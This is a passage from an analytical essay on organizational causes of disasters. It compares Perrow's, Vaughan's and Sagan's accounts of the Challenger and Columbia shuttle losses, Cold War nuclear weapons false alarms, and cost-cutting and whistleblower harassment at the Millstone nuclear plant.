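Perrow criticizes Vaughan in his afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. The afterword reviews the accidents and research of the previous fifteen years, and much of it concerns who gains from risk and who controls the account of what went wrong. Perrow insists that the trouble lies in organizations, which people with power use for their own purposes, and not simply in capitalism. He regrets not having emphasized this more in 1984.

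Some of Perrow's evidence is about how companies move risk elsewhere. Chemical companies give their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors, whose workers have less experience and lower pay. The industry's safety statistics leave out these workers when they die, so Perrow says the companies export both the risks and the statistics. All the dead at Texas City six years later were contractors.

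Perrow also grew suspicious of official investigations, including some he had relied on. His student Leo Tasca compared government reports on four ship collisions with the evidence from later lawsuits. In all four, the investigators had ignored facts that would have made the shipowners liable, and the courts in effect overturned their findings. Perrow had used one of the four in his book. He also admitted that he had interviewed air traffic controllers on the assumption that safety was their main purpose. The journalist William Langewiesche, who did not assume this, found that they judged themselves mostly by how many planes they could land.

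In the afterword, Perrow also considered power when he discussed sociological theories of confusion and shared belief. He accepted that organizations negotiate their picture of a risk, but he wanted to know which negotiators had the most resources. He criticized Vaughan on this point because he thought she had minimized the reports of waste and corruption at NASA and the accounts critical of its managers, including one by Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had argued against the launch. According to Perrow, the engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and were told to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. People who had since left the organization described the night as an exercise of power. Perrow concluded that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

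Former employees speak more freely than current ones, but they may also be angrier, and Perrow does not weigh this. Tasca's discovery does not help him much here either, because Tasca's investigators had protected the owners, whereas the Challenger commission was harder on NASA's managers than Vaughan was.

Perrow accepted gradual drift as an explanation for some accidents. In the same afterword he praises Scott Snook's study of two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. For three years the fighter pilots, the helicopter crews and the crew of the radar plane that watched over both had each departed slightly from written procedure, for sensible local reasons, until the departures combined. Nobody in that case had warned of the danger and then lost an argument about it, whereas somebody at Thiokol had.

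### Who could overrule whom

Vaughan's account is strongest on the years before 1986. It explains why the same engineers who protested that night had kept recommending launches despite the damage, a record that fits poorly with any story of heroic engineers and villainous managers. It also explains their poor charts and their colleagues' silence. Perrow concedes that the engineers "fumbled the ball", though he thinks the unexpected pressure to launch had unsettled them.

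Vaughan's account is weaker on the final decision to launch. By then the engineers no longer considered the risk acceptable, at least for a launch in that cold, and their managers made the decision without them. If a shared belief had settled the matter, one would expect the engineers to have changed their minds first. Vaughan's finding that nobody broke a rule answers the charge of misconduct but not Perrow's argument about power, because the rules gave the managers authority to overrule the engineers.

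The standard of proof also favored launching. NASA's reviews normally required engineers to show with numbers that a flight was safe. That night managers held a recommendation against flying to the same standard, so the engineers in effect had to prove that the flight was unsafe. Vaughan agrees that the judgment of the experts closest to the hardware should have been enough to stop a launch in such unusual conditions. She attributes the failure to everyone following the usual procedure out of habit. That is plausible, but the managers were in a far better position than the engineers to relax the standard, and the lack of data counted against the people with less authority.

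The power explanation also has a difficulty, because if people at the NASA sites expected a cancellation, NASA was not exactly ordering Thiokol to launch. But a contractor that wants to please its customer may not need an order, and Meiksins suggests that the hierarchy between the two organizations mattered. He points out that Thiokol voiced its worries only after NASA asked, and that NASA reacted aggressively when it did.

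Perrow's account is the better one on who made the decision that night, but it does not establish that the managers knowingly risked seven lives. They overrode a clear recommendation not to launch, but the evidence behind it was ambiguous, and most of the engineers did not expect a catastrophe either. The warning also did not reach the top of NASA. The launch therefore does not qualify as what Perrow calls executive failure. The best evidence of whether the managers knowingly took the risk would be what Thiokol's managers said to one another while they were off the call, especially whether they talked about the O-rings or about keeping NASA happy.

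### Vaughan's answer: the people who set the schedule

Vaughan had addressed much of this criticism in a 1998 article, a year before the afterword appeared. She argued that "powerful elites" in NASA's top ranks, Congress and the White House had set up the tragedy. As the Apollo program wound down, the Vietnam War was draining the federal budget. NASA won support for the shuttle by promising a reusable "space bus" that would fly many times a year and cover much of its own cost by carrying commercial satellites. That promise turned a research agency into something like a business with production targets. NASA's leaders also handed much more work to contractors, which overloaded its engineers with paperwork, and put civilians aboard to publicize the program.

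In her account, culture is how decisions at the top reached engineers who had never met the decision-makers. This supports Perrow's claim about elites. But she denies that the elites meant harm or broke any law, and says their bargains seemed normal to them too.

Allinson thinks Vaughan contradicts herself by treating the disaster as a mistake, because her own book describes top officials deliberately weakening NASA's internal safety system. They cut safety staff and testing, and they disregarded a 1984 report from the agency's own safety advisory panel warning that the shuttle was not yet ready for routine operation. He adds that NASA had picked Thiokol's design although it ranked last of four for engineering.

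Perrow is wrong to treat "mistake" as a word for something trivial, since mistakes can be grave. But the facts he picks out are more damaging to NASA's leaders than anything in the teleconference, because the leaders had been warned and had time to act. The warning was about the whole shuttle rather than the O-rings, which makes it comparable to the general audits that reached BP's executives in London.

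Vaughan also argued that a penalty can deter only someone who sees that he is doing wrong and weighs the consequences. If years of small decisions have made an action look proper, the person expects only benefits from it and doesn't consider the penalty. Firing the manager leaves the successor with the same schedule, budget and list of accepted risks. Fining the organization makes it poorer, which increases the pressure that caused the trouble. She still wanted punishment for accountability and restitution. For prevention, she proposed that regulators visit often enough to notice what insiders no longer see, and that they require top administrators to match their goals to their resources.

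These proposals would limit what the people at the top can demand, so in practice she and Perrow are closer than his complaint suggests. The proposals are weak on who would impose these limits. A regulator can confront a company, but NASA's impossible schedule came from bargains with Congress and the White House, which create the regulators.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth and its crew of seven died. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose on flights for years, and engineers had accepted it much as they had accepted damage to the O-rings. A few days after the accident, the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that hit the wing and dismissed it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan says that whoever held his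 job before 1986 might have said the same about O-ring erosion.

The accepted explanation of the launch in 1986 was largely that managers had broken rules, not that NASA had a bad culture. Vaughan's book came out only in 1996. *NASA Revisited* describes how the Columbia investigators took her on as a consultant and had her write a chapter of their report, and how NASA asked for her advice on changing its organization only after that report appeared. Nobody at the top of NASA had seriously tried to act on her diagnosis before then, so it had not failed.

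The loss of Columbia is strong evidence against blaming Challenger on a few reckless managers, since different managers repeated the pattern seventeen years later. It is less useful for choosing between Vaughan and Perrow, because both can explain the repetition. In Vaughan's analysis, NASA still had goals too ambitious for its funds and still prized efficiency and deference to hierarchy. Perrow would have expected the same result as long as the same kind of people set the same kind of targets. The second loss also suggests that Reason left out something important when he refused to trace Columbia back to budgets, although tight budgets also lay behind dozens of flights that landed safely.

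### What talk of safety culture leaves out

By the time of the Columbia accident, "safety culture" was becoming a standard diagnosis in many industries. Silbey found that references to it in popular and academic writing increased more than fourfold between 2000 and 2007. Her 2009 review distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. Some writers mean the attitudes of individuals, which they hope to measure and improve. Others mean an organization that managers can engineer to learn from its errors. Sociologists and anthropologists usually mean something that grows out of people's interactions and also shapes them, and that managers cannot simply install. Vaughan's work belongs with this last group, and Silbey lists her beside Perrow among the critics.

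Silbey objects that talk of the first two hides conflicts of interest and shifts responsibility downward. Both also assume that good habits can make a dangerous technology manageable, so the option of doing without it is left out of the discussion.

Silbey sets this in a longer history. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industrial countries stopped looking for a careless worker to blame for each injury and spread the cost through insurance, compensation and regulation. This also prevented accidents, because insurers had money at stake and paid for the first fire departments and for laboratories that tested electrical equipment. From the late twentieth century, advocates of free markets dismantled much of this system, and Silbey argues that safety culture became popular as a replacement that puts responsibility back on individuals. Perrow's example of the reinsurer that cut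 its inspectors fits this history.

Her argument explains why the idea appeals to managers better than it shows that the idea does harm. Showing harm would require comparing accident rates with and without such programs. Her argument also fits Challenger imperfectly, since the public blamed middle managers rather than the lowest-ranking staff. But failed attempts to change the culture of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut give some reason to share her doubts.

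Silbey suggests that researchers study whether competing centers of power inside an organization make it safer. Thiokol's engineers were free to object and did so loudly, but they had no independent way to keep pressing their objection with NASA once their managers had overruled it.

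## Nuclear weapons accidents: conflicting interests without profit

NASA was a public agency, but the company that made the boosters for the Challenger launch had a commercial interest in pleasing its customer. The American forces that handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War had no shareholders and sold nothing. If their accidents fit Perrow's account of power, that account does not depend on a profit motive. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined these accidents in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. No American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and Sagan wanted to know whether the military had been skillful or lucky.

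Sagan compared two theories. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons and early-warning systems as complex, tightly coupled technologies, so Sagan expected serious trouble if normal accident theory was right. Perrow had named as his rival the high-reliability research of La Porte, Roberts and others, which implied that a well-run organization could avoid such trouble. Sagan then searched military archives for episodes that might show which theory fit better.

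### A false alarm in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. American missile-warning radars all faced north, so the air force hurriedly set three other radars to watch the island. One at Moorestown, New Jersey, began watching Cuba on October 24. The other two, at Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, were supposed to provide an independent check, but neither was working yet. The crews expected five minutes or less between detecting a missile and its impact. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long passages of Sagan's account.

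On October 26 an American Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida appeared on the Moorestown radar screens. Nobody had arranged to tell the radar crews about such launches. After a few tense minutes they saw that the missile was heading southeast, away from the country. The air force sent a colonel to Florida to explain the problem, and by the next day the test center had changed its policy on announcing launches. Sagan counted part of this as good news, because the crew had distinguished a friendly missile from a hostile one with only one radar, and the organization had learned quickly.

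The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps, which relies heavily on Sagan, describes the next and more serious alarm. Shortly before 9 a.m. on October 28, the Moorestown crew were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and told NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, that a missile would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9:02 passed without an explosion, the operators explained what had happened.

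This looks like one of Perrow's system accidents, since the tape and the satellite were each harmless alone. But the satellite should not have surprised the radar crews, because another facility normally told them which satellites to expect. Someone had given that facility other work for the duration of the crisis.

Laredo, which the air force had added to catch Moorestown's errors, came into operation later that day. At 5:26 p.m. its operators mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD could not tell that the call came from the new station. It assumed the call came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and so gave the false report more weight. Moorestown did not correct the mistake. By the time NORAD's commander heard of the warning, nobody had reported an impact, and headquarters gave it little credence.

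### What the official reports left out

In the passages that Kelly quotes, Sagan says that the official reports on these radars listed no serious false warnings, and that one recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. He then found at least three such warnings in log books, unit histories and interviews. One was a false report of a nuclear strike on Florida, and a commander who read only the official report would not have known about it.

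The omission served the people who had built and run the system. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suggests that many mishaps stayed unknown because people wanted to avoid blame and protect the reputation of their unit or command. That is plausible but hard to prove in a particular case, because an officer summarizing weeks of work may leave out a few minutes' scare without meaning to deceive anyone.

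The Air Defense Command's own history offers only limited evidence of concealment. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, mentions no false alarm in its pages on the emergency radars, but those pages cover only Thomasville, which began work on October 30, two days after the Tampa warning. They report that technicians finished converting the Thomasville radar on schedule, but omit the breakdowns that, according to Sagan, kept it out of action for over 16 percent of the emergency. In December NORAD's commander congratulated his forces on their "efficient and thoroughly professional" reaction to the crisis, according to an article by NORAD's command historian for the American Historical Association (2014).

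### The bomber near Thule

The American radar at Thule, in Greenland, was there to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. A Soviet attack might begin by destroying it, so the military needed to know whether losing contact with Thule meant war. On November 24, 1961, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, lost all contact with NORAD and the northern warning radars. Bomber crews started their engines. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule radioed the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place.

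By 1968 NORAD could check on Thule through a direct radio link, a second link relayed by a B-52, and a "bomb alarm", a sensor that would send a red signal at the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast destroyed it. On January 21, 1968, fire broke out aboard the B-52, which PS Audio's *Command and Control* attributes to cushions that blocked a heating vent. The crew bailed out before they could contact headquarters, and the empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the plane was carrying four nuclear bombs. Their conventional explosives went off and contaminated the area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

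Nobody could have guaranteed that outcome, because in bombs of that period an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives might have set off a nuclear one. A nuclear explosion would have destroyed the bomber, probably cut the direct link, and turned the bomb alarm red, and all three signals would have indicated an attack. Sagan later wrote about "the problem of redundancy problem" in *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of a book on nuclear accidents. He shared Perrow's view that backups add complexity, and thought they also give operators false confidence.

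Officials in Washington would then have had to work out that an American plane was the cause. But the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. The military had apparently changed the route without telling the White House. Not telling the White House suited the Strategic Air Command, which did not have to defend the flights to civilians, but it may also have been an unintended lapse of the kind Vaughan called structural secrecy. Neither explanation involves money. This was also not what Perrow called executive failure, at least by the president, because he could not knowingly accept a risk that nobody had told him about.

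Commanders created the danger of a false warning by having one bomber both stand ready to attack the Soviet Union and keep watch on the radar station. The watch required only a radio, but the bomber carried nuclear bombs because it also had to be ready to attack. An investigator could still blame the cushions, and therefore the crew, for the crash. The United States responded quickly to the accident, which nobody could hide, by ending its airborne alert flights the next day.

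### Sagan's political theory

Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow, but that complexity and coupling explained only part of it. In his 1994 article *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, he described a hazardous organization as a collection of groups that have different aims and compete for scarce resources.

In a nuclear force, readiness competes with safety as output does at a refinery. During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed to prepare the first Minuteman missiles without waiting for the normal safety checks. The launch codes were usually stored separately, but the base had no armed guards to spare for moving them, so staff kept the codes and the launch equipment in the silo with the missile, where one person could have launched it. The crews and staff were meeting the goal their commanders had set.

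Even leaders who put caution first may fail to impose it. On October 22, 1962, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad, agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several of Norstad's subordinates raised the alert level anyway at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. This complicates Perrow's claim about elites, because the people at the top wanted restraint and officers below them took the risk.

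Sagan also argued that after something goes wrong, groups keep information from one another and conceal failures when they can. When they cannot, he wrote in a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote, the version of events "favored by the most powerful actors" often prevails. Blame then falls on the nearest operator instead of on a faulty design or senior management, so the organization learns the wrong lesson. After a Titan missile exploded at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, the secretary of the air force told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate", according to The American Scholar.

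Perrow had said some of this in 1984, when he wrote that blaming a design leads to expensive shutdowns and blaming managers threatens the people in charge, whereas blaming operators "preserves the system". Sagan showed that people can have similar motives where there are hardly any profits to protect. Some profit was involved, since private contractors helped run the Moorestown and Laredo radars, and Sagan says that the Laredo crews were inadequately trained. But the rush to get the radar working explains the poor training at least as well as cost cutting does.

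### Leaders who put safety first

High-reliability researchers describe a very different kind of organization. The blog post *High reliability organizations* lists the conditions Sagan drew from their work. Leaders put safety first and say so clearly. The organization has independent backups, lets the people closest to a danger act on it, trains constantly, and learns from accidents and near misses. Most of these conditions depend on the first, because leaders pay for the backups and decide whether to reward or punish people who report bad news.

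Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the first condition almost never holds. La Porte and Consolini had reported that leaders in the organizations they studied valued both safety and performance, and that everyone agreed on these goals. Dulac and his coauthors reply that such agreement is easy in those organizations. Safety is the main purpose of air traffic control, and officers on an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, speed may matter more than the safety of the crew. They found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, so this part of their argument is untested. Sagan's incidents supply some of the missing evidence, since they involved a military under the pressure of a real crisis.

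Roberts classes an organization as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues also criticize this test, because almost any organization that survives in a dangerous business would pass it.

### Perrow's welcome and La Porte's complaint

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book. In his article, Perrow called the book an "enhancement" of his theory and welcomed the addition of group interests and power. Princeton University Press still advertises the book with his remark that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". With interests included, the theory can explain why organizations often try less hard to be safe than they could. This lack of effort became Perrow's main complaint in 2012.

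In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins argues that bringing in interest groups and power replaces Perrow's theory instead of expanding it. The objection is strong because the revised theory implies that an organization with different priorities might have avoided accidents that the original theory called inevitable. The Tampa alarm fits both versions, since it came from both an unlucky coincidence and a decision to give the satellite trackers other work. Both explanations can be true, but the coincidence suggests simplifying the system or doing without it, while the decision suggests changing who sets its priorities.

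In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte complained that Sagan had assembled a single optimistic theory out of separate studies and then refuted it. La Porte's group had described how a few organizations with excellent records worked, and had not claimed that the same practices would make any organization safe. This is a fair point about what the researchers had written. But if they only described organizations whose leaders already put safety first, their findings are no basis for predicting how a nuclear force that puts readiness first will perform.

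### What could settle the dispute

Nancy Leveson and her coauthors complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that there seems to be no systematic way to resolve the debate. Each side collects examples, and the same examples can support both. Readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence that the country was lucky or that its defenses worked well.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence of safety. As an illustration, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 mishaps had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 percent. A perfectly safe system would always survive, so a record without disaster is only about 1.2 times as likely with a perfectly safe system as with one that carried this much risk.

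Leveson and colleagues blame vague definitions. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, and he admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the ratings partly from how often each industry had accidents. If he did, using his chart to explain accidents is partly circular. High-reliability researchers treated air traffic control as tightly coupled, although its designers keep aircraft far apart to create slack. Leveson and colleagues want researchers to measure these properties in the design of each system, and to compare only systems with similar hazards. That would test the claim about complexity, but not Sagan's claim about interests.

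His claim is easier to check, because it concerns what organizations do with bad news. If he is right, log books should be more alarming than official reports, and organizations should need outside pressure to learn lessons that threaten a powerful group. The 1962 radars fit the first prediction. The evidence on learning is mixed. The air force quickly arranged advance notice of missile tests, which took little effort. Changing a bomber's route was also easy, but it took much longer. In August 1962 a B-52 strayed to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Commanders decided on a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old one throughout the crisis. Ordinary slowness explains that delay just as well as politics does.

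A test tape caused another false warning on November 9, 1979, when an exercise running on a NORAD computer showed officers at four command centers a full-scale Soviet attack. Several planes took off, including the president's emergency command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars and ended the alert within six minutes. The equipment was different from Moorestown's, but both crews had been running simulated attacks on a working warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but assured him that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. Senator Charles Percy happened to be at NORAD headquarters during the alarm. Members of Congress asked questions, the General Accounting Office investigated, and the military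 built a separate site for running test tapes, 17 years after the Tampa warning.

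## The Millstone nuclear plant: failure by executives

Perrow introduced the term "executive failure" to describe the Millstone nuclear power plant in Waterford, Connecticut. None of the earlier cases clearly qualifies. Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, held down spending on three reactors for about a decade, until federal regulators refused to let any of them restart. The plant never had a major accident, but lawsuits opened the company's files, so outsiders could read what staff had told the executives and how the executives responded.

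Perrow (2007) tells the story in a chapter of *The Next Catastrophe* called "Are Terrorists as Dangerous as Management?" His main source is a book by the economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal. Both had given expert testimony for ten small utilities that had contracts to buy power from Northeast and had sued it. This work gave them access to records that researchers hardly ever see, but it also put them on one side of the dispute.

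### Cutting costs before competition arrived

In the mid-1980s Millstone had a good safety record and few unplanned shutdowns. Northeast was highly profitable, but its executives feared deregulation. New rules required utilities to buy surplus electricity from factories and to let rival producers send cheaper power over their lines, which would push prices down. Most of the industry expected competition to take a long time to develop, but Northeast expected it to be fierce by 1990 and hired the consulting firm McKinsey to help it prepare.

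Some nuclear operators lowered costs by running their plants more efficiently. Northeast instead announced in 1986 that it would spend less on maintenance and staff, especially at its nuclear plants, which cost more to run than its oil and coal plants. The company shed 1,100 jobs and saved nearly $70 million a year at its nuclear plants. Its profits rose every year after 1989.

Unplanned shutdowns soon followed, some caused by corroded pipes that the company had failed to maintain. In 1991 the nuclear plants ran less than half the time. According to Perrow, regulatory accounting let Northeast charge the cost of a shutdown to future years, when it expected revenue to cover it, so a shutdown hardly touched reported profits for a year or two. He is answering the argument, common among economists, that a utility needs no outside pressure to look after its plants because a closed plant earns nothing.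 Meanwhile the competition that had justified the cuts still had not arrived.

### Warnings and harassment

Executives had early notice of the cuts' effects. An internal memo from around 1990 lists excessive overtime, a loss of qualified staff, and required inspections that the plants could not carry out. An internal task force urged engineers to aim for "excellence in performance and not cost containment", which directly contradicted the cost-cutting strategy.

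Time's *Nuclear Warriors* (1996) describes a 1991 report that Mario Bonaca, the director of engineering, wrote for Bernard Fox, who was chief executive when the article appeared. Bonaca warned of a "cultural problem" in which staff chronically failed to follow procedures and managers tolerated willful violations of federal rules. Fox told the magazine that the company had been working on the problem but that fundamental change was hard.

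Employees who reported specific defects could suffer for it. Paul Blanch, a supervisor, had pursued a fault in instruments that measure the water level in reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, investigated how the company treated him. The NRC (1993) announced that managers had accused him of unprofessional conduct, tried to keep him from chairing an industry committee on the instruments, and tried to insert criticism of him into an internal audit. The company's own consultant concluded that Blanch had suffered harassment, but senior managers did not promptly stop it. Other workers told investigators that his case had made them unwilling to raise safety concerns.

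Lawyers for Northeast Utilities argued that nobody had intentionally discriminated against Blanch, but the NRC fined the company $100,000. It imposed a second $100,000 fine in 1994 for the harassment of an engineer, according to a later NRC announcement. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1996) proposed a third fine in a case involving a contract worker.

### The leaking valve

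In May 1993 a valve on a two-inch pipe at Millstone's second reactor began to leak reactor coolant. Operators could not isolate the valve from the reactor, so replacing it meant shutting down for about two weeks, by Perrow's account. Managers kept the reactor running. Workers drilled into the joint, injected sealant, and hammered the metal with a small pneumatic tool to hold the sealant in. They repeated this about 30 times, according to the NRC (1993). On August 5 one of the valve's four bolts failed, the leak grew, and operators had to shut the reactor down.

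The company appointed a team of managers to investigate. Their *Independent Review Team Report* (Millstone Nuclear Power Station, 1993) concluded that the repairs had brought the reactor "very close" to a small loss-of-coolant accident. The managers' explanation, which resembles Reason's, was that similar repairs had worked before on less critical pipes, the organization had become overconfident, and people who knew about the work did not appreciate how serious a failure would be.

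One episode in the team's account supports this reading. A contractor reported a crack in the valve, and the duty officer recommended a shutdown. The unit's director consulted the company's stress engineers, who thought a crack highly unlikely, and after two days of checks the staff decided there was none. The director had made it clear that he would shut the reactor down if the crack was real. Other employees also recommended a shutdown, but nobody forwarded their advice to him because it seemed to repeat what he had already heard. He seems to have weighed the evidence in good faith, but he did not have all the evidence he should have had.

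Perrow emphasizes the contract inspectors, who feared they would lose future work if they raised safety issues. One saw a significant risk but still signed off to avoid a confrontation with management. The review team reported that managers often talked about the need to keep the plant running, while safety "sometimes appeared only to be implied". So there was real misunderstanding, but the company's priorities also discouraged people from correcting it.

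Eric DeBarba, the vice president for nuclear engineering services, chaired the team. The NRC later raised the fine for the repair from the normal $50,000 to $237,500, partly because the company's long-term plans did not address the engineers' role in it.

### George Galatis and the fuel pool

Used reactor fuel stays hot for years, so plants keep it in cooled pools of water. In March 1992, an engineer named George Galatis was ordering a part for the pool's cooling system at Millstone's oldest reactor and looked up how much heat the system had to remove. According to Time, he found no such calculation for the plant's actual refueling practice. Crews moved the whole core into the pool at once, which put in almost three times as much heat as the safety analysis allowed for.

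Galatis reported this in June and got no answer for three months. The company then hired one consultant after another. The first agreed with him and warned that the pool could boil if its main cooling system failed. In October 1993 he wrote to Fox, by then the company's president, and mentioned the criminal penalties for misconduct in dealings with the NRC. A second consultant also agreed with him. The third, a retired NRC official, grilled Galatis about his motives but eventually suggested that the company reward him. The company started moving the fuel in stages, according to Time, but left the cooling system as it was.

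DeBarba argued that the calculations were too cautious, that the pool had never boiled, and that staff would have plenty of time to react if it began to overheat. He called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion and asked why people who lived near the plant would want it to be unsafe. His position was reasonable in 1992 but much less so by March 1994, when all three consultants had sided with Galatis.

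Galatis took the matter to the NRC, then learned that its staff had known about the practice since at least 1987, a date Time bases on safety reports he found. He also found operating logs showing that crews had once moved fuel 65 hours after shutdown, a quarter of the required wait. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the improper refueling had gone on for 20 years but, according to Time, found no evidence of a conspiracy between the company and the agency.

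This part of the story fits Perrow's argument less well than he suggests. If the practice was 20 years old in 1995, it began about a decade before the cost-cutting strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused it. The practice was not unique to Millstone either. A nationwide review by the NRC found that nine plant sites had to change their licenses or their refueling practices. The NRC (1999) decided that the company had acted in "careless disregard" of the rules, but that the pool had always had an adequate margin of safety. The strategy may, however, explain why the company spent two years hiring consultants instead of improving the cooling.

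### The shutdowns and the guilty pleas

Millstone's oldest reactor closed for refueling in November 1995 and never reopened. The other two closed early in 1996, and the NRC would not let them restart until the company reformed its management. In December 1997 the agency proposed a $2.1 million fine, which it described as its largest ever (NRC, 1997). Connecticut's utility regulators ruled that Northeast could not charge its customers for the cost of the shutdowns, because its executives had mismanaged the plants.

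In 1999 two subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities pleaded guilty to 25 federal felonies, and the company agreed to pay $10 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The felonies included falsifying the credentials of control-room operators, the Associated Press reported in *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*. Prosecutors thought this could have left the plant operated by people unable to prevent a crisis, according to Grist. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binding Plea Agreement* (1999) with one of the subsidiaries covers six of the felonies, all water pollution offenses. It set a fine of $3.35 million and recorded a pledge to donate $1.65 million.

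Despite the number of felonies, the pleas are limited evidence of executive failure. The reported offenses concern pollution and false statements to regulators, not the maintenance cuts or the valve. The defendants were also companies, so no executive admitted to anything.

Perrow writes that Northeast declared bankruptcy in 1999, which appears to be a mistake. That year the New York utility ConEd agreed to merge with it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when ConEd later tried to withdraw, it was mainly worried that rising power prices might someday bring Northeast close to bankruptcy. In 2002 Northeast's shares still traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and Dominion (2002), which had bought Millstone, announced that Northeast would reimburse it for an old fine. A page after mentioning bankruptcy, Perrow describes the company's destruction as the forced sale of its power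 plants. Even this overstates the scandal's effect, because Connecticut's deregulation law required Northeast to sell its nuclear plants by January 2001.

### What Perrow meant by executive failure

In what Perrow calls an executive failure, executives make "deliberate, knowing choices" that harm the organization, its customers or its surroundings. He distinguishes this from three other kinds of failure. Organizational failure is the everyday kind, in which workers or managers do their jobs badly or lack the resources their jobs demand. In a strategic failure, executives choose a bad plan without seeing where it will lead. In a regulatory failure, a public authority does not set or enforce the rules.

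Perrow applied the distinction to the many faults that inspectors had found at Millstone, such as poor training, neglected maintenance and threats against employees. He thought these faults, which the inspectors treated as bad management, were the predictable results of the cost-cutting strategy, and that the executives knew it. He wrote that lower-level managers had obeyed rather than failed.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal called Millstone a strategic failure. Perrow first offers "executive failure" as a better name for the same thing, but then says the two differ because only in an executive failure do the executives know what they are doing. Distinguishing an executive failure from a terrible business plan therefore depends entirely on evidence of what the executives knew.

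The knowledge Perrow has in mind is knowledge of a risk. He says plainly that Millstone's executives did not want to come close to a meltdown, and that their failure was to ignore warnings from their own experienced staff. His definitions yield four tests:

- Top executives or the board made the decision. This rules out organizational failure.
- The company's own staff warned them.
- The executives understood the danger. A warning is evidence of this but does not prove it, since they may have misread or disbelieved it. This test rules out strategic failure.
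- The decision caused harm or a serious risk of harm.

### Half a day's savings

A saving of $70 million a year is about $192,000 a day, so the fine for harassing Blanch was roughly what the company saved in 12 and a half hours. The NRC announced four other fines of between $50,000 and $62,500, in 1991, 1992, September 1993 and May 1995. Together with the fines for harassment and for the valve repair, that makes at least eight fines between July 1991 and June 1996, for a total of $750,000.

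| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of Blanch, 1993 | $100,000 | Half a day |
| Valve repair, 1993 | $237,500 | 1.2 days |
| Eight fines, 1991–1996 | $750,000 | 4 days |
| NRC's record fine, 1997 | $2.1 million | 11 days |
| Guilty pleas, 1999 | $10 million | 52 days |

Blanch complained to the NRC that its enforcement was ineffective and that harassment would continue until the agency deterred it. The figures support his complaint, but they understate what the company stood to lose, because the NRC could also close the plants, and a long closure would cost far more than any fine.

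The threat of closure did not affect everyone equally. If, for example, closing all three reactors would cost the company $700 million, saving $70 million a year would pay off for shareholders as long as the cuts added less than a 10 percent chance of closure each year. An executive whose pay rose with profits, and who could expect a generous settlement on leaving, might accept a much higher chance of closure. People living near the plant would also face the danger of a radiation leak, but would receive none of the executives' bonuses.

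The executives' pay fits this reasoning. In 1994, the year after the valve repair, the two top executives' compensation rose by 37 percent. When Fox and another senior executive, R. W. Busch, left, they received $1.6 million and $3.0 million, together more than six times the total of the eight fines. Shareholders sued the trustees and officers for mismanagement, but *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1997) reported that the settlement required the defendants' insurers to pay the $25 million.

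In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001), MacAvoy and Rosenthal conclude that ignoring the risk of closure was in management's interest, particularly between 1992 and 1996, but not in investors' interest. Perrow doubts the claim about investors, since the two economists offer no evidence that investors disliked the high earnings while they lasted. He also criticizes them for measuring risk almost entirely by its effect on shareholders.

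Incentives gave executives a reason to run the risk, but they do not prove that the executives reasoned this way. Pay also rises for executives who honestly believe in a bad strategy.

### Why a safety culture could not take root

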